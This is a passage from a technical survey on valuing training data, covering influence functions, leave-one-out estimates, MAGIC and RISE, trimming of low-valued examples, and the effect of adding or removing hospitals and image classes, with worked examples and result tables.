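They concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, which they call the *proximal Bregman response function*. To compute it, they start from the trained model and raise its loss on the chosen example, while penalising changes to its predictions on the training data and to its parameters. They deleted random digit images one at a time, and the table gives the rank correlation of influence estimates with this quantity and with two kinds of retraining.

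| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues point out that the third quantity still helps with tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. That is fair, but the estimate is still a poor leave-one-out value, because the correlations with retraining from scratch are all close to zero. This may be partly due to the target, since removing one image among thousands has a tiny effect on a retrained network, and each correlation is based on only about 20 deletions.

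Recent papers have largely accepted this reading. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar in language models, treats its scores as the model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a prediction of retraining without it. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of target matters even when there is no estimation error. In a logistic regression on pictures of clothing, where the effects could be computed accurately, removing an example and merely changing its weight gave different rankings. The ranking from an inverse-Hessian calculation was also nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from a single training step on the example. Two methods can therefore disagree even if each estimates its own target correctly, so anyone using a published estimator to discard data should first check that its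 target is removal followed by retraining.

### Removing an example from one step of training

Another approach follows the training run. Neural networks learn by *stochastic gradient descent*, which at each step takes a small batch of examples, computes their gradients and moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. *Trajectory-specific leave-one-out* is the change in the final validation loss if one example had been missing from its batch at one step, with the starting parameters and every other batch kept the same. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) named this quantity and introduced a way to estimate it with less computation, building on a 2019 proposal by Hara and colleagues.

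Suppose the example z appears at step s of a run with T steps. Leaving it out changes the parameters after that step by η_s∇ℓ(z, θ_s), where η_s is the learning rate at that step. Each later step then alters the difference. To a first approximation, step k multiplies it by I − η_kH_k, where I is the identity matrix and H_k is the Hessian for that step's batch. The effect on the final validation loss is therefore

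$$\text{LOO}_i^{(s)} \approx \eta_s\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)^{\top} \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla \ell(z_i, \theta_s),$$

with the latest step's factor on the left of the product.

In a model with one parameter where η_kH_k is 0.1 at every step, the product shrinks the difference by 10% per step, leaving 35% after 10 steps and about 0.5% after 50. Later examples that teach the model the same thing gradually erase an early example's effect, so an example keeps more of its influence when nothing similar follows it.

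Wang and colleagues show that the ordinary influence function is a special case. It approximates the average of this quantity over every step at which the example could have appeared, if the parameters, curvature and learning rate stay constant throughout training, none of which do in real training runs.

Computing the product directly would require a Hessian for every training step. Wang and colleagues approximate each Hessian from the gradients of the examples in the batch, compress the gradients, and work backwards from the last step. For each example, they store a list of numbers called its *data value embedding*. Multiplying it by the gradient of any validation loss gives the example's estimated value, so new validation data require no new pass through training.

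They checked the estimates against real retraining on a small network and a tenth of the digit images, leaving out 100 random examples one at a time. The estimates had a high rank correlation with the true effects, whether they removed an example from only the last pass over the data or from every pass. The influence function's correlation was very weak. They then applied the method to a language model with 410 million parameters. The method processed 668 examples a second when computing the stored values, against 42 for LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions, and used about the same disk space, roughly 170 gigabytes. They did not retrain the language model without individual examples, so the evidence of accuracy comes from the small network. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, while most language models train with Adam, an algorithm that rescales each step.

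The language-model results show how much timing can matter. Examples seen in a brief opening phase had a large influence on the final model. Those in the long stretch that followed had little, and influence then rose gradually towards the end. Choosing batches carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked nearly as well as doing so throughout. This complicates valuation, because two copies of the same document can have different values if the model happened to see one earlier. A document's value therefore depends on the training run as well as on the data.

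### Differentiating the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to each training example's weight. It fixes all randomness, including the starting parameters and data order, so that the final model depends only on these weights. It then works backwards through the run, starting with how the test loss depends on the final parameters. At each earlier step, it calculates how the loss depends on the parameters at that point and on the weights of the examples in that batch. Adding up the weight contributions from all steps gives the derivative. The only remaining approximation is extrapolating from a slight change in weight to full removal, the same extrapolation that gave 1.63 instead of 1.0 in the regression.

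That extrapolation worked very well in the networks they tried. They repeatedly deleted a random 1% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the predicted and actual losses on test examples. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, where the best existing method reached 0.25. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions and answers. Existing methods did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. The predictions became less accurate as they deleted more data, up to 20%.

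These tests delete many examples at once, and a leave-one-out value concerns just one. The step from one to the other is reasonable. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, prove that when scores are added up over random subsets, the correlation between two sets of totals equals the correlation between the individual scores. If effects roughly add up at 1%, a high correlation on the totals means the individual estimates are good too. (Groups chosen because they are similar are a harder case than random ones.)

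For each test loss it explains, the method takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10. Ilyas and Engstrom regard this as a major limitation, but it matters less for data valuation because, as Chen and colleagues note, one backward pass can handle any weighted combination of test losses. If the utility is minus the average loss over a validation set, a single pass is enough to estimate the value of every training example. For 50,000 images, that takes the equivalent of four to six training runs in all, instead of the 50,001 needed for leave-one-out retraining.

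An analyst who wants separate values for many validation examples must either run many passes or accept much worse estimates. Chen and colleagues' method, SPELL, combines the test losses to reduce the number of passes. They tested it on 500 test examples, deleting 1% of the training data. The table shows the average rank correlation with retraining.

| Backward passes | Method | Image classifier | Language model (92 million parameters) |
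|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 | MAGIC | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL beat the other affordable methods, but a fifth of the passes gave about half the correlation.

MAGIC has two other limits. First, it requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights produce well-behaved changes in the model, and many standard training recipes are not smooth. One workaround is to start the valuation after a few hundred training steps, but this leaves the data used in those steps without a value. Second, MAGIC predicts the change for one particular run. Dropping an example and retraining with new random settings may produce a different change, so for that purpose Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the estimates over several runs.

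### Estimates for the largest language models

For a large model's full training data, even a few times the compute used for training is impractical, and so is storing the gradients. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* that the gradients of 10,000 examples for a model with seven billion parameters would fill about 140 terabytes.

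Their method, RISE, uses only the model's output layer, the *readout*, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. At each position in a text, the gradient for this layer is the product of two lists: the final internal state and the error in the predicted probabilities. Running the model forwards gives both lists without computing gradients through the other layers. Ran and colleagues also found that the output layer had far larger gradients than a typical layer, by a factor of up to 27.8 in a model with 32 billion parameters. RISE compresses the two lists, along with a second version of the error that treats words with similar meanings as similar. It then scores a training example by how closely its compressed record matches that of the validation text.

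RISE's stored records were up to 112 times smaller than those of RapidIn, an earlier method based on full gradients. This allowed RISE to score data for a 32-billion-parameter model, where RapidIn ran out of memory. The tests covered finding training examples that planted a hidden behaviour, separating financial from medical text, and selecting high-quality text. Continued training on the text RISE selected gave better results than training on the baselines' selections.

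These results support RISE as a search and selection tool, but they are weaker evidence about leave-one-out values. The score leaves out the inverse Hessian, so it doesn't account for how far the other examples would make up for the missing one. Ran and colleagues also did not check the scores by retraining without particular examples, which is understandable for a model with 32 billion parameters.

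When researchers check an estimator for language models by retraining, they use much smaller models and much larger deletions. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compares its estimates with the losses of GPT-2 models fine-tuned on 100 random halves of a small text collection. *Under the Influence* (2026) instead tests whether influence functions recover particular properties they should have.

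## Removing individual examples with negative values

Once every training example has a leave-one-out value, from either retraining or an estimate, the analyst can remove the examples with negative values and train again. This approach worked for the team with four providers, who dropped D. It is less reliable for individual examples, because hundreds of them may have negative values, most of them close to zero, and the analyst usually removes them all at once.

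### The procedure

The analyst splits the data into training, validation and test sets, and computes the value of each training example on the validation set. The analyst then chooses a threshold, removes every example whose value falls below it, retrains on the rest, and compares the new model with the original on the test set.

Zero is the natural threshold, but a more cautious analyst might remove only examples well below zero, or a fixed share, such as the lowest-valued 10%. A fixed share works in experiments where the researchers deliberately corrupted 10% of the labels, but outside such experiments nobody knows the right share. Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, make this point while re-running an earlier comparison of valuation methods. They also found that most values are close to zero and a few are far above or below it, and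 they suggest setting the cut-off where the curve of sorted values bends.

When the validation set is small, many examples can have a value of exactly zero. Trimming keeps them, but some experiments discard them along with the negative ones, which can make a big difference.

An analyst can also retrain at several thresholds and pick the one that scores best on the validation set.

After trimming, the analyst can compare the new model with one trained on all the data to see whether trimming was worth doing. A second comparison, with a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random, shows whether the values carried any information. If random removal lowers accuracy by two points and trimming lowers it by one, the values were informative, but the analyst should still have kept all the data.

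### One removal and many removals

If example i has a value of −0.2 percentage points, then by definition V(N ∖ {i}) is V(N) + 0.2. Removing that example alone is certain to raise the validation score by 0.2 points, because the analyst has already trained the model without it and measured the score. This assumes that training on the same data always gives the same model. The test score may still rise or fall.

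There is no such guarantee for two examples. The utility without both i and j is

$$V(N \setminus \{i,j\}) = V(N) - \text{LOO}_i - \left[ V(N \setminus \{i\}) - V(N \setminus \{i,j\}) \right].$$

The term in square brackets is the value of j in a collection that no longer contains i. It can differ from j's original value and even have the opposite sign.

Suppose a model predicts the temperature of a cellar by averaging its training readings, which are 8, 8, 14 and 14 degrees. The one validation reading is 10 degrees, and the utility is minus the squared error.

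| Readings used for training | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 14, 14 | 11 | 1 |
| 8, 8, 14 | 10 | 0 |
| 8, 14, 14 | 12 | 4 |
| 8, 8 | 8 | 4 |

Removing one 14 lowers the squared error from 1 to 0, so each 14 has a value of −1. Removing one 8 raises the error to 4, so each 8 has a value of 3. Trimming therefore removes both 14s, which raises the error from 1 to 4. Adding the two values would predict an improvement of 2, which is impossible because the error was only 1. Together, the two 14s offset the low readings slightly too much, but removing both leaves nothing to offset them.

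Removing many examples at once is safe to the extent that their separate effects add up. The tests of MAGIC against retraining suggest that they often do for a small random deletion. But the analyst picked the examples with negative values because each one pulls the model away from the validation data, so many of them probably pull in the same direction, as the two 14s did. Removing them all is therefore more likely to go too far.

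### Recomputing after each removal

The safer method is to remove only the example with the lowest value, recompute the values of all the others, and repeat until none is negative. With the cellar readings, this removes one 14, after which the other 14 has a value of 4 and each 8 has a value of 1, so the procedure stops with an error of zero.

The validation score rises at every step, but the procedure takes many training runs. The first round takes n + 1 runs. The second takes n − 1, because the score of the remaining data is already known from the first round, and each later round takes one fewer. An analyst who continued until no data were left would need 1 + n(n + 1)/2 runs, or about n²/2. For 1,000 examples this is 500,501 runs, compared with 1,001 for computing the values once. At one second per run, computing the values once takes about 17 minutes, while recomputing them until no data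 are left takes nearly six days.

Most analysts would stop much earlier. Removing 100 of the 1,000 examples one at a time, and checking once more that no negative values remain, takes 95,951 runs, or about 27 hours. Removing them in batches of ten cuts this to about 10,500 runs, though each batch carries a smaller version of the risk of one-shot trimming. Estimates that need only one trained model reduce the number of runs far more. With ordinary linear regression, the exact shortcut needs a single fit per round, so removing 100 examples takes about 100 fits. An influence function would also need only one trained model per round for a neural network, but its estimates there are often too poor to rely on.

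Recomputing the values still measures the effect of removing only one example at a time, so two copies of the same bad example can both remain if removing either alone changes nothing. It also requires many more comparisons on the same validation examples, which makes it more likely that some removals will appear to help by chance. This makes it even more important to keep a separate test set.

### Where the claim that trimming works comes from

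Papers on data markets sometimes treat the usefulness of trimming as settled. Azcoitia, Paraschiv and Laoutaris (2020), in *Computing the Relative Value of Spatio-Temporal Data*, write that leave-one-out "has proven to be valuable" for improving an algorithm's results by trimming data with negative values. Their own experiments used pooled taxi records to study how to divide payments, and they found the method unsuitable for that purpose. They cite Ghorbani and Zou for the claim about trimming, but that paper gives much weaker support.

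The experiment most relevant to cleaning data used three training sets in which some of the labels were wrong:

| Data | Model | Training examples | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | Naive Bayes | 3,000 | 600 |
| Photographs of flowers | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 100 |
| Pictures of tops and shirts | Small neural network | 1,000 | 100 |

Ghorbani and Zou computed the values on a separate set of 1,000 examples. They then inspected the training examples from the lowest value upwards and measured how quickly they found the wrong labels. Inspecting 100 flower photographs at random would find about 10 of the 100 errors, so a useful score has to do better than that. Ranking by Shapley value exposed the errors fastest in all three cases. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with logistic regression but was about as good as random inspection with the other two models.

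Retraining a neural network changes its answers for reasons unrelated to the missing example, which explains the network's result. Naive Bayes has no such randomness. It classifies a message from counts of features in the training data, and removing one message out of 3,000 barely changes those counts. Most removals probably flipped few or none of the 1,000 answers, so leave-one-out would have had little basis for ranking the messages.

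This experiment measures how well a score finds errors for a person to correct. Corrected examples stay in the training data, so it does not measure the accuracy of a model trained without the suspect examples. Ghorbani and Zou also ran removal experiments, in which they valued 1,000 patients' records for predicting breast cancer, and another 1,000 for skin cancer, with logistic regression models that were 68.7% and 56.4% accurate. Removing patients in order of Shapley value, starting with the lowest, improved predictions for a separate group of patients. A faster approximation of the Shapley value also did better than leave-one-out when they repeated the label and patient experiments.

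Their most striking gain came from photographs of skin lesions. They trained a classifier on 1,155 images of seven kinds of lesion from Google's image search, expecting some to be mislabelled or irrelevant, and tested it on images that specialists had taken and labelled. They valued the training images using 400 of the specialists' images and then retrained, which raised accuracy on 400 others from 29.6% to 37.8%. Random guessing would score about 14%.

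This is not evidence for leave-one-out trimming, because the values were Shapley values and deleting the negative ones was only part of the method. Ghorbani and Zou also weighted each remaining image in proportion to its value, and they do not report how much of the gain came from each step. The same combination raised accuracy from 84.1% to 91.5% for classifying the gender of faces, and from 87.5% to 90.1% for tagging veterinary notes. In all three cases the training data came from a different population than the one the model was meant for, so there was more to gain from discarding data than with an ordinary training set.

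So the citation supports a narrower claim, that leave-one-out can help to find mislabelled examples with some models.

### A direct test

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, came much closer to testing leave-one-out trimming. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on digits from another collection, USPS, then repeated the experiment in the other direction. They valued the training digits on 1,000 images from the target collection, kept only the digits with positive values, retrained, and measured accuracy on 1,000 other target images.

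| Values used for trimming | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None (all data kept) | 31.70% | 23.35% |
| Leave-one-out | 29.40% | 23.53% |
| Sampled Shapley | 44.90% | 29.55% |
| Nearest-neighbour leave-one-out | 37.40% | 24.50% |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley | 47.00% | 29.80% |

Removing examples with negative leave-one-out values lowered accuracy by 2.3 points in one direction and raised it by less than 0.2 in the other. Using sampled Shapley values instead, for the same model and data, raised accuracy by 13.2 and 6.2 points, so the data clearly contained harmful examples that leave-one-out did not identify.

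But this experiment kept only digits with positive values, so it discarded those valued at zero as well as the negative ones. Leave-one-out probably gave many digits a value of zero, since dropping one digit in 1,000 often changes none of the 1,000 answers. Some of the loss may therefore come from discarding harmless or useful digits. Removing only the digits with negative values would have been a fairer test.

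The last two rows of the table use a *nearest-neighbour classifier* instead of logistic regression to compute the values. This model labels a new example by a vote among the K training examples most similar to it, and Wu and colleagues used the share of correct votes as the utility. Both kinds of value then have exact formulas that need no retraining. When one of the K neighbours is removed, the next most similar example replaces it. The removed example's value is therefore 1/K if its vote was right and its replacement's is wrong, −1/K in the reverse case, and zero if the two votes agree. Every example outside the K nearest gets zero.

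To see why the zeros matter, suppose K = 1 and there are four training examples whose labels, from nearest to farthest, are wrong, right, right and wrong for a given validation example.

| Training example | Label | Leave-one-out value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | Wrong | −1 | −2/3 |
| Second | Right | 0 | 1/3 |
| Third | Right | 0 | 1/3 |
| Farthest | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

Removing the nearest example corrects the answer, so leave-one-out and Shapley both give it a negative value, and removing examples with negative values works with either method. Keeping only examples with positive values works with Shapley, which keeps the two examples with the right label. With leave-one-out, it would delete the entire training set because no example has a positive value.

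Leave-one-out did better with the nearest-neighbour utility than with logistic regression accuracy, gaining 5.7 points from MNIST to USPS. One likely reason is that vote counts reflect effects too small to change the final answer. But when Wu and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour version to look for wrong labels, it did about as well as random selection.

### Why averaging might help

Wu and colleagues also compare leave-one-out and Shapley values mathematically, asking whether the higher-valued of two examples is also expected to help more when added to a random dataset. For the nearest-neighbour classifier and a single validation example, they prove that this is true of the Shapley value for every pair of training examples, under a mild assumption about the data. They prove it for leave-one-out only when both examples are among the K nearest to the validation example. With K = 5 and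 1,000 training examples, that is 10 of the 499,500 pairs.

Averaging an example's value over different collections matters to someone who wants to reuse the example with other, unknown data. It matters less for trimming, where the rest of the collection is known and the leave-one-out value measures exactly the effect of the first removal. The case for averaging gets stronger as the analyst removes more examples, because the collection becomes less like the one used to value them.

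A second result limits how far apart the values can be for stable learning algorithms, in which one example among n changes the loss by at most C/n, with C a constant. The gap between the values of any two examples is at most C/(n − 1) for leave-one-out and C(1 + ln(n − 1))/(n − 1) for Shapley. With 1,000 examples, the Shapley limit is about eight times the leave-one-out limit. These are upper limits, so they do not prove that Shapley values are more spread out, but they fit the pattern in the experiments.

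### How well leave-one-out finds corrupted examples

*OpenDataVal* provides the broadest comparison, covering eleven valuation methods and a baseline that assigns random values. Its main results come from logistic regression on six tabular datasets, with 1,000 training examples and 50 repetitions of each experiment. The researchers corrupted 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the training examples, either by flipping labels or by adding random noise to the inputs. They then computed the values, used a clustering algorithm to split them into a high and a low group, and measured with an F1 score how well the low group matched the corrupted examples.

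Leave-one-out did about as well as random at finding flipped labels and noisy inputs. The benchmark's version of the influence function, which compares models trained on random subsets with and without each example, was also close to random. The ordinary Shapley value did better than random on both tasks, though no method was best at everything.

Wibiral, Belaid and colleagues (2024), in *LossVal*, repeated these tasks with small neural networks. Averaged over six classification datasets and the same four levels of corruption, the F1 score for finding wrong labels was 0.173 for leave-one-out, 0.212 for the sampled Shapley value and 0.355 for the nearest-neighbour Shapley value. Their own method, which learns a weight for each example during training, scored 0.544.

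At these levels of corruption, flagging a random half of the examples would on average score about 0.19, and flagging every example about 0.22. Leave-one-out scored lower than both, and the sampled Shapley value did no better than flagging every example.

On the six regression datasets, leave-one-out scored 0.002, exactly the same as six other methods, including the Shapley value. The score is therefore weak evidence about leave-one-out in particular. The clustering step probably failed on these methods' values and picked out almost no suspects.

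### Removing the best examples is a different test

*OpenDataVal* also includes a point removal experiment, in which leave-one-out did slightly better than random. The experiment removes the examples with the highest values first, retrains each time and measures how fast accuracy falls. A fast fall means that the method identified the most helpful examples. This result doesn't show that trimming works, because trimming removes the examples with the lowest values and needs accuracy to rise.

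A valuation method can be good at identifying harmful examples but bad at identifying helpful ones, or the reverse. In the same benchmark, Data-OOB was the best method at finding wrong labels but often did worse than random at removing the most helpful examples. AME, which estimates values by fitting a regression to the scores of many random subsets, was among the best at removing helpful examples and among the weakest at finding corrupted ones.

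The benchmark's point addition experiment does look at the bottom of the ranking. It starts with no data and adds the lowest-valued examples first, so a good method keeps the model poor for as long as possible. Leave-one-out generally beat random here too, though several other methods did clearly better. This experiment is a little closer to trimming, but it measures how poorly a model performs when trained on only the worst examples. An analyst who trims wants to know how much the full model improves without them, and removing a few bad examples from 1,000 may hardly improve it.

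The re-evaluation by Semmler and de Benito Delgado also leaves the removal of low-valued examples out of its main results, although they describe this test and expect the removal to raise accuracy. The main results cover the removal of high-valued examples and the detection of wrong labels. They kept separate training, valuation and test sets for nine datasets, with 500 training examples in all but one, and ran every experiment 20 times. The Banzhaf value was the best at picking out the most helpful examples in eight of the nine datasets, but it was poor at finding wrong labels.

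The one advantage of leave-one-out, the baseline in these experiments, was that its ranking stayed the same from run to run. With sampled Shapley values, no example stayed at the top in all 20 runs. Leave-one-out's stability is expected when the data split is fixed, because the method has no sampling error and the models were mostly deterministic, but it doesn't show that the ranking is good.

Semmler and de Benito Delgado also tested whether, to save compute, values from a simple model can be used to select data for a more complex one. On four of the nine datasets, for most of the methods, removing the examples with the highest values under logistic regression initially made almost no difference to a gradient boosting classifier (a model built from many small decision trees). Values computed with one model may therefore be a poor guide to which examples to remove when training another.

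### Trimming with better scores

Trimming can work when the scores identify the harmful examples. Kwon and Zou (2023) tested this in *Data-OOB* by training 800 decision trees, each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training data. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the examples. An example's score is the share of the trees trained without it that predict its label correctly. If most of those trees predict a different label, the label is probably wrong. Unlike leave-one-out, this method does not remove an example and measure the change in utility.

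Kwon and Zou switched 10% of the labels in twelve datasets, then removed training examples one at a time, starting with the lowest score. After each removal they retrained a logistic regression and tested it on 3,000 other examples. Accuracy rose most steeply over the first 20% of removals, which they attribute to the removal of mislabelled examples. On the "pol" dataset, with 10,000 training examples, accuracy rose from 87.9% to 90.9%, apparently with only the best-scored fifth of the data left. On "jannis", a model trained on the best-scored fifth was 72.2% accurate, only 0.3 points below the model trained on all the data.

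The methods seem to perform differently because some scores find wrong labels better than others. On "pol", the new score found them with an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.28 for the nearest-neighbour Shapley value and 0.10 for AME. Trimming by AME did about as well as removing examples at random, because AME gave most examples a value of exactly zero, so their order was random. Leave-one-out often has the same problem with ties. Kwon and Zou did not include leave-one-out in this comparison, but in the benchmark results on smaller training sets, it was close to random at finding wrong labels.

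One in ten labels in "pol" was deliberately wrong, so a cleaner dataset would gain less from removing examples. The score is a share between 0 and 1 with no natural cutoff between helpful and harmful examples, so the analyst needs validation examples to decide how much to remove. A low score means only that the label is hard to predict from the other data, which can also be true of a correct label on a rare kind of example. Removing such examples could hurt the model on the cases where it has the least data.

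## Removing whole data sources

Removing one example among thousands rarely changes a model's accuracy, but removing a hospital that supplied a fifth of the records often does. There are also far fewer hospitals than patients, so it is practical to retrain without each hospital, even several times.

Trimming is also safer when there are few sources. If three of 16 sources have negative values, there are eight ways to keep or drop those three. The analyst has already trained on four of these combinations (the full collection and the three with one source missing), so four more runs are enough to find the one that scores best.

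Removing a large source is complicated because it both shrinks the training set and changes the mix of the remaining data.

### Separating the amount of data from the mix

Suppose a hospital supplied 2,000 of 10,000 patient records. The model is 84% accurate with all the records and 83% accurate without that hospital's, so the hospital's leave-one-out value is 1 percentage point. If the analyst replaces the hospital's records with 2,000 new ones from the other hospitals, accuracy rises to 86%. The hospital's records improved the model, but less than the same number of records from the other hospitals did.

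If R is the replacement data, the leave-one-out value splits into two parts:

$$\text{LOO}_i = \underbrace{V(N) - V((N \setminus \{i\}) \cup R)}_{\text{effect of the mix}} + \underbrace{V((N \setminus \{i\}) \cup R) - V(N \setminus \{i\})}_{\text{effect of the amount}}$$

In the example, the mix contributes −2 points and the amount contributes 3. An analyst who can't get more data should keep the hospital's records, but one choosing whose records to buy next year should buy from the other hospitals.

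If there are no spare records, the analyst can instead draw 8,000 records at random from all the hospitals, train a model on them, and compare it with the model trained on the other hospitals' 8,000 records. This isolates the effect of the mix of hospitals, though with fewer training records than the model the analyst will actually use.

Developers of language models usually fix the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model trains on, so when they remove a source, they use more text from the others. For example, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* compares candidate mixtures of 100 billion tokens each, keeping English at 90 to 93% of each mixture and varying the sources that make up the rest.

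This control fails when the remaining sources have too little unrepeated text. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a Portuguese language model, compared four mixtures at about 46 billion tokens each, but had to repeat one small mixture about five times to reach that size. A model generally learns less from five passes over the same text than from five times as much text, so that mixture's score partly reflects its small size.

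### How a source does harm

The simplest case is a source with wrong labels, such as provider D in the four-source example. Labelling errors can do more damage when they come from one provider. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out, but a hospital that records a disease by its own unusual rule makes the same mistake in every record, and the model can learn the rule.

A source can also have correct labels but describe the wrong population. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, give a simple model of this. Suppose 1,000 records come from a source at distance 0.1 from the population the model will serve, and another 3,000 come from a source at distance 0.5. If distances average in proportion to size, the combined data are at distance (1,000 × 0.1 + 3,000 × 0.5) / 4,000 = 0.4. Adding the second source makes the data set four times larger but moves it much further from the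 target population. Real distance measures don't average this simply, but Shen and colleagues prove that, for a common family of them, adding a sufficiently distant source does increase the distance. The model gets worse if the benefit of the extra data doesn't outweigh the harm from that increase.

In the best-known example of an apparently harmful source, Ghorbani and Zou valued the 22 centres that supplied data to UK Biobank, a British health research database, by how much each helped a model predict future cancers. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. This was a Shapley value, not a leave-one-out value, so it does not show whether removing Nottingham and keeping the other 21 centres would have helped.

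Ghorbani and Zou suggest that Nottingham's patients differed from the general population. In the data as a whole, age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer, with older people more likely to be diagnosed. In Nottingham, diagnosed and healthy people did not differ significantly in age.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The colon cancer data covered 3,180 people, an average of about 145 per centre, and in a group that small a real difference in age can easily fail to reach statistical significance. The researchers also valued the centres for skin and breast cancer, which gave 66 values in all, so one of them might stand out by chance.

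Third, a data source can harm a model by distorting the proportions of the training data. Suppose that 20% of one hospital's X-rays show pneumonia and only 2% of another's do. Each collection may be correctly labelled and useful alone. When the two are pooled, the hospital an image came from becomes a strong clue to the diagnosis, and a model that learns this clue will miss pneumonia at the second hospital. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, describes sensitivity to mixture proportions as specific to large language models, because other models usually train on data from a single domain. The experiments with hospital data suggest that the problem is more general.

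### Adding a hospital can lower performance

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with between 100,000 and 243,000 images. For each of nine diagnostic labels, they trained a neural network on one collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested each model on images from the two collections. They split the test images into four groups, the diseased and the healthy from each collection, and scored each model by its lowest accuracy across the groups.

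Adding the second collection lowered this score in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the added images came from one of the two places where the model was tested. When the pooled data was cut down to the size of the single collection, the score fell in 51% of comparisons, so part of the benefit of a second collection had come from having more images.

In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for the groups that a guess based on the hospital would get right and fell for the others. We would expect this if the model was using the hospital as a clue. Such clues are hard to remove from X-rays. A network trained to identify the source could use a patch of 8 by 8 pixels to distinguish two of the collections from the other two almost perfectly.

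Balancing the collections often repaired the harm. Compton and colleagues discarded images, mostly healthy ones, from the collection with less disease until the proportions of disease matched. This improved the score in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, and in 33 of them the pooled data then beat the single collection. So a negative value may be a reason to try rebalancing a source before removing it. But balancing lowered the score in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had already helped.

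The choice of score matters here. Compton and colleagues point out that a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues found that pooling one pair of hospital datasets raised average accuracy. The score Compton and colleagues use can fall while the average rises. Its median for pneumonia was only 0.16 before anyone added data, so many of these models were already failing one group of patients badly.

Shen and colleagues trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die, using data from 12 American hospitals. Each hospital supplied 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5. Adding one hospital's data raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third, so the same data helped or harmed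 depending on which hospital the model was for.

They also tried to predict which additions would help. They trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and treated the hospitals as distant if it could do so easily. For one hospital, they then compared three additions of equal size.

| Training data | AUC at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Its own patients only | 0.842 |
| Plus the three closest hospitals | 0.855 |
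| Plus the three most distant hospitals | 0.826 |
| Plus a mixture of all the hospitals | 0.842 |

Because the additions were the same size, the differences between them come from the mix. But the differences are small, and at most of these hospitals a test set of 400 patients would include only about 20 to 40 deaths. Across all pairs of hospitals, the distance correlated at only −0.30 with the change in AUC, so it is a rough screening tool. For one of the more flexible models, even adding the three most distant hospitals helped slightly at another hospital.

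Data from elsewhere can even be better than a hospital's own. At one hospital, a model trained on another hospital's patients beat one trained on local patients by 0.06. Only 1.9% of the local patients died, which would be about 28 deaths in 1,500 records, so the local data probably had too few deaths to learn from.

More recent work on *federated learning*, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records, examines how removal affects the hospital that leaves. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) reports results for models trained without each hospital in turn and tested on the missing hospital's patients. Accuracy fell by 34.4 points for one hospital in a heart disease dataset, and the largest drop in a skin image dataset was 42 points. An ordinary leave-one-out value, measured on everyone's patients, could miss most of this loss if the hospital is small.

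In one exception, the shared model appeared to perform better on a group of cancer patients without that group's own data under 11 of 13 ways of combining the hospitals' contributions. However, the group's test set included only four deaths, and the researchers declined to interpret the result. In another exception, with skin image data, some of the combining rules let the largest centre dominate the shared model, and the other five centres lost at most 0.7 points by leaving.

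The benefit of joining also depends on how much data a hospital already has. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) covers three health systems and 12 prediction tasks in adult critical care. Pooling all the records gave modest gains over training on one system's complete data, and helped most when local data were scarce.

### Removing image classes before transfer

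In *transfer learning*, a model trains on a large general dataset and then adapts to a smaller target task. A data source here can be a whole category of the general dataset. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) examines which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs hurt the model's performance on 11 other image tasks.

"A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning" does not use leave-one-out to measure the influence of ImageNet classes. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, so removing one might change nothing, while removing all of them might change a lot. The paper instead uses 7,540 models, each trained on a random half of the classes. A class's influence is the models' average confidence in the right answer when their training data included the class, minus the average when it did not. Each model took about half an hour to train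 on one graphics processor, or about 3,800 hours in total.

They then removed the classes with the most negative influence and retrained. They compared this with the more intuitive approach of keeping only the classes that a dictionary of word meanings linked to the target task. The table shows accuracy on five of the tasks.

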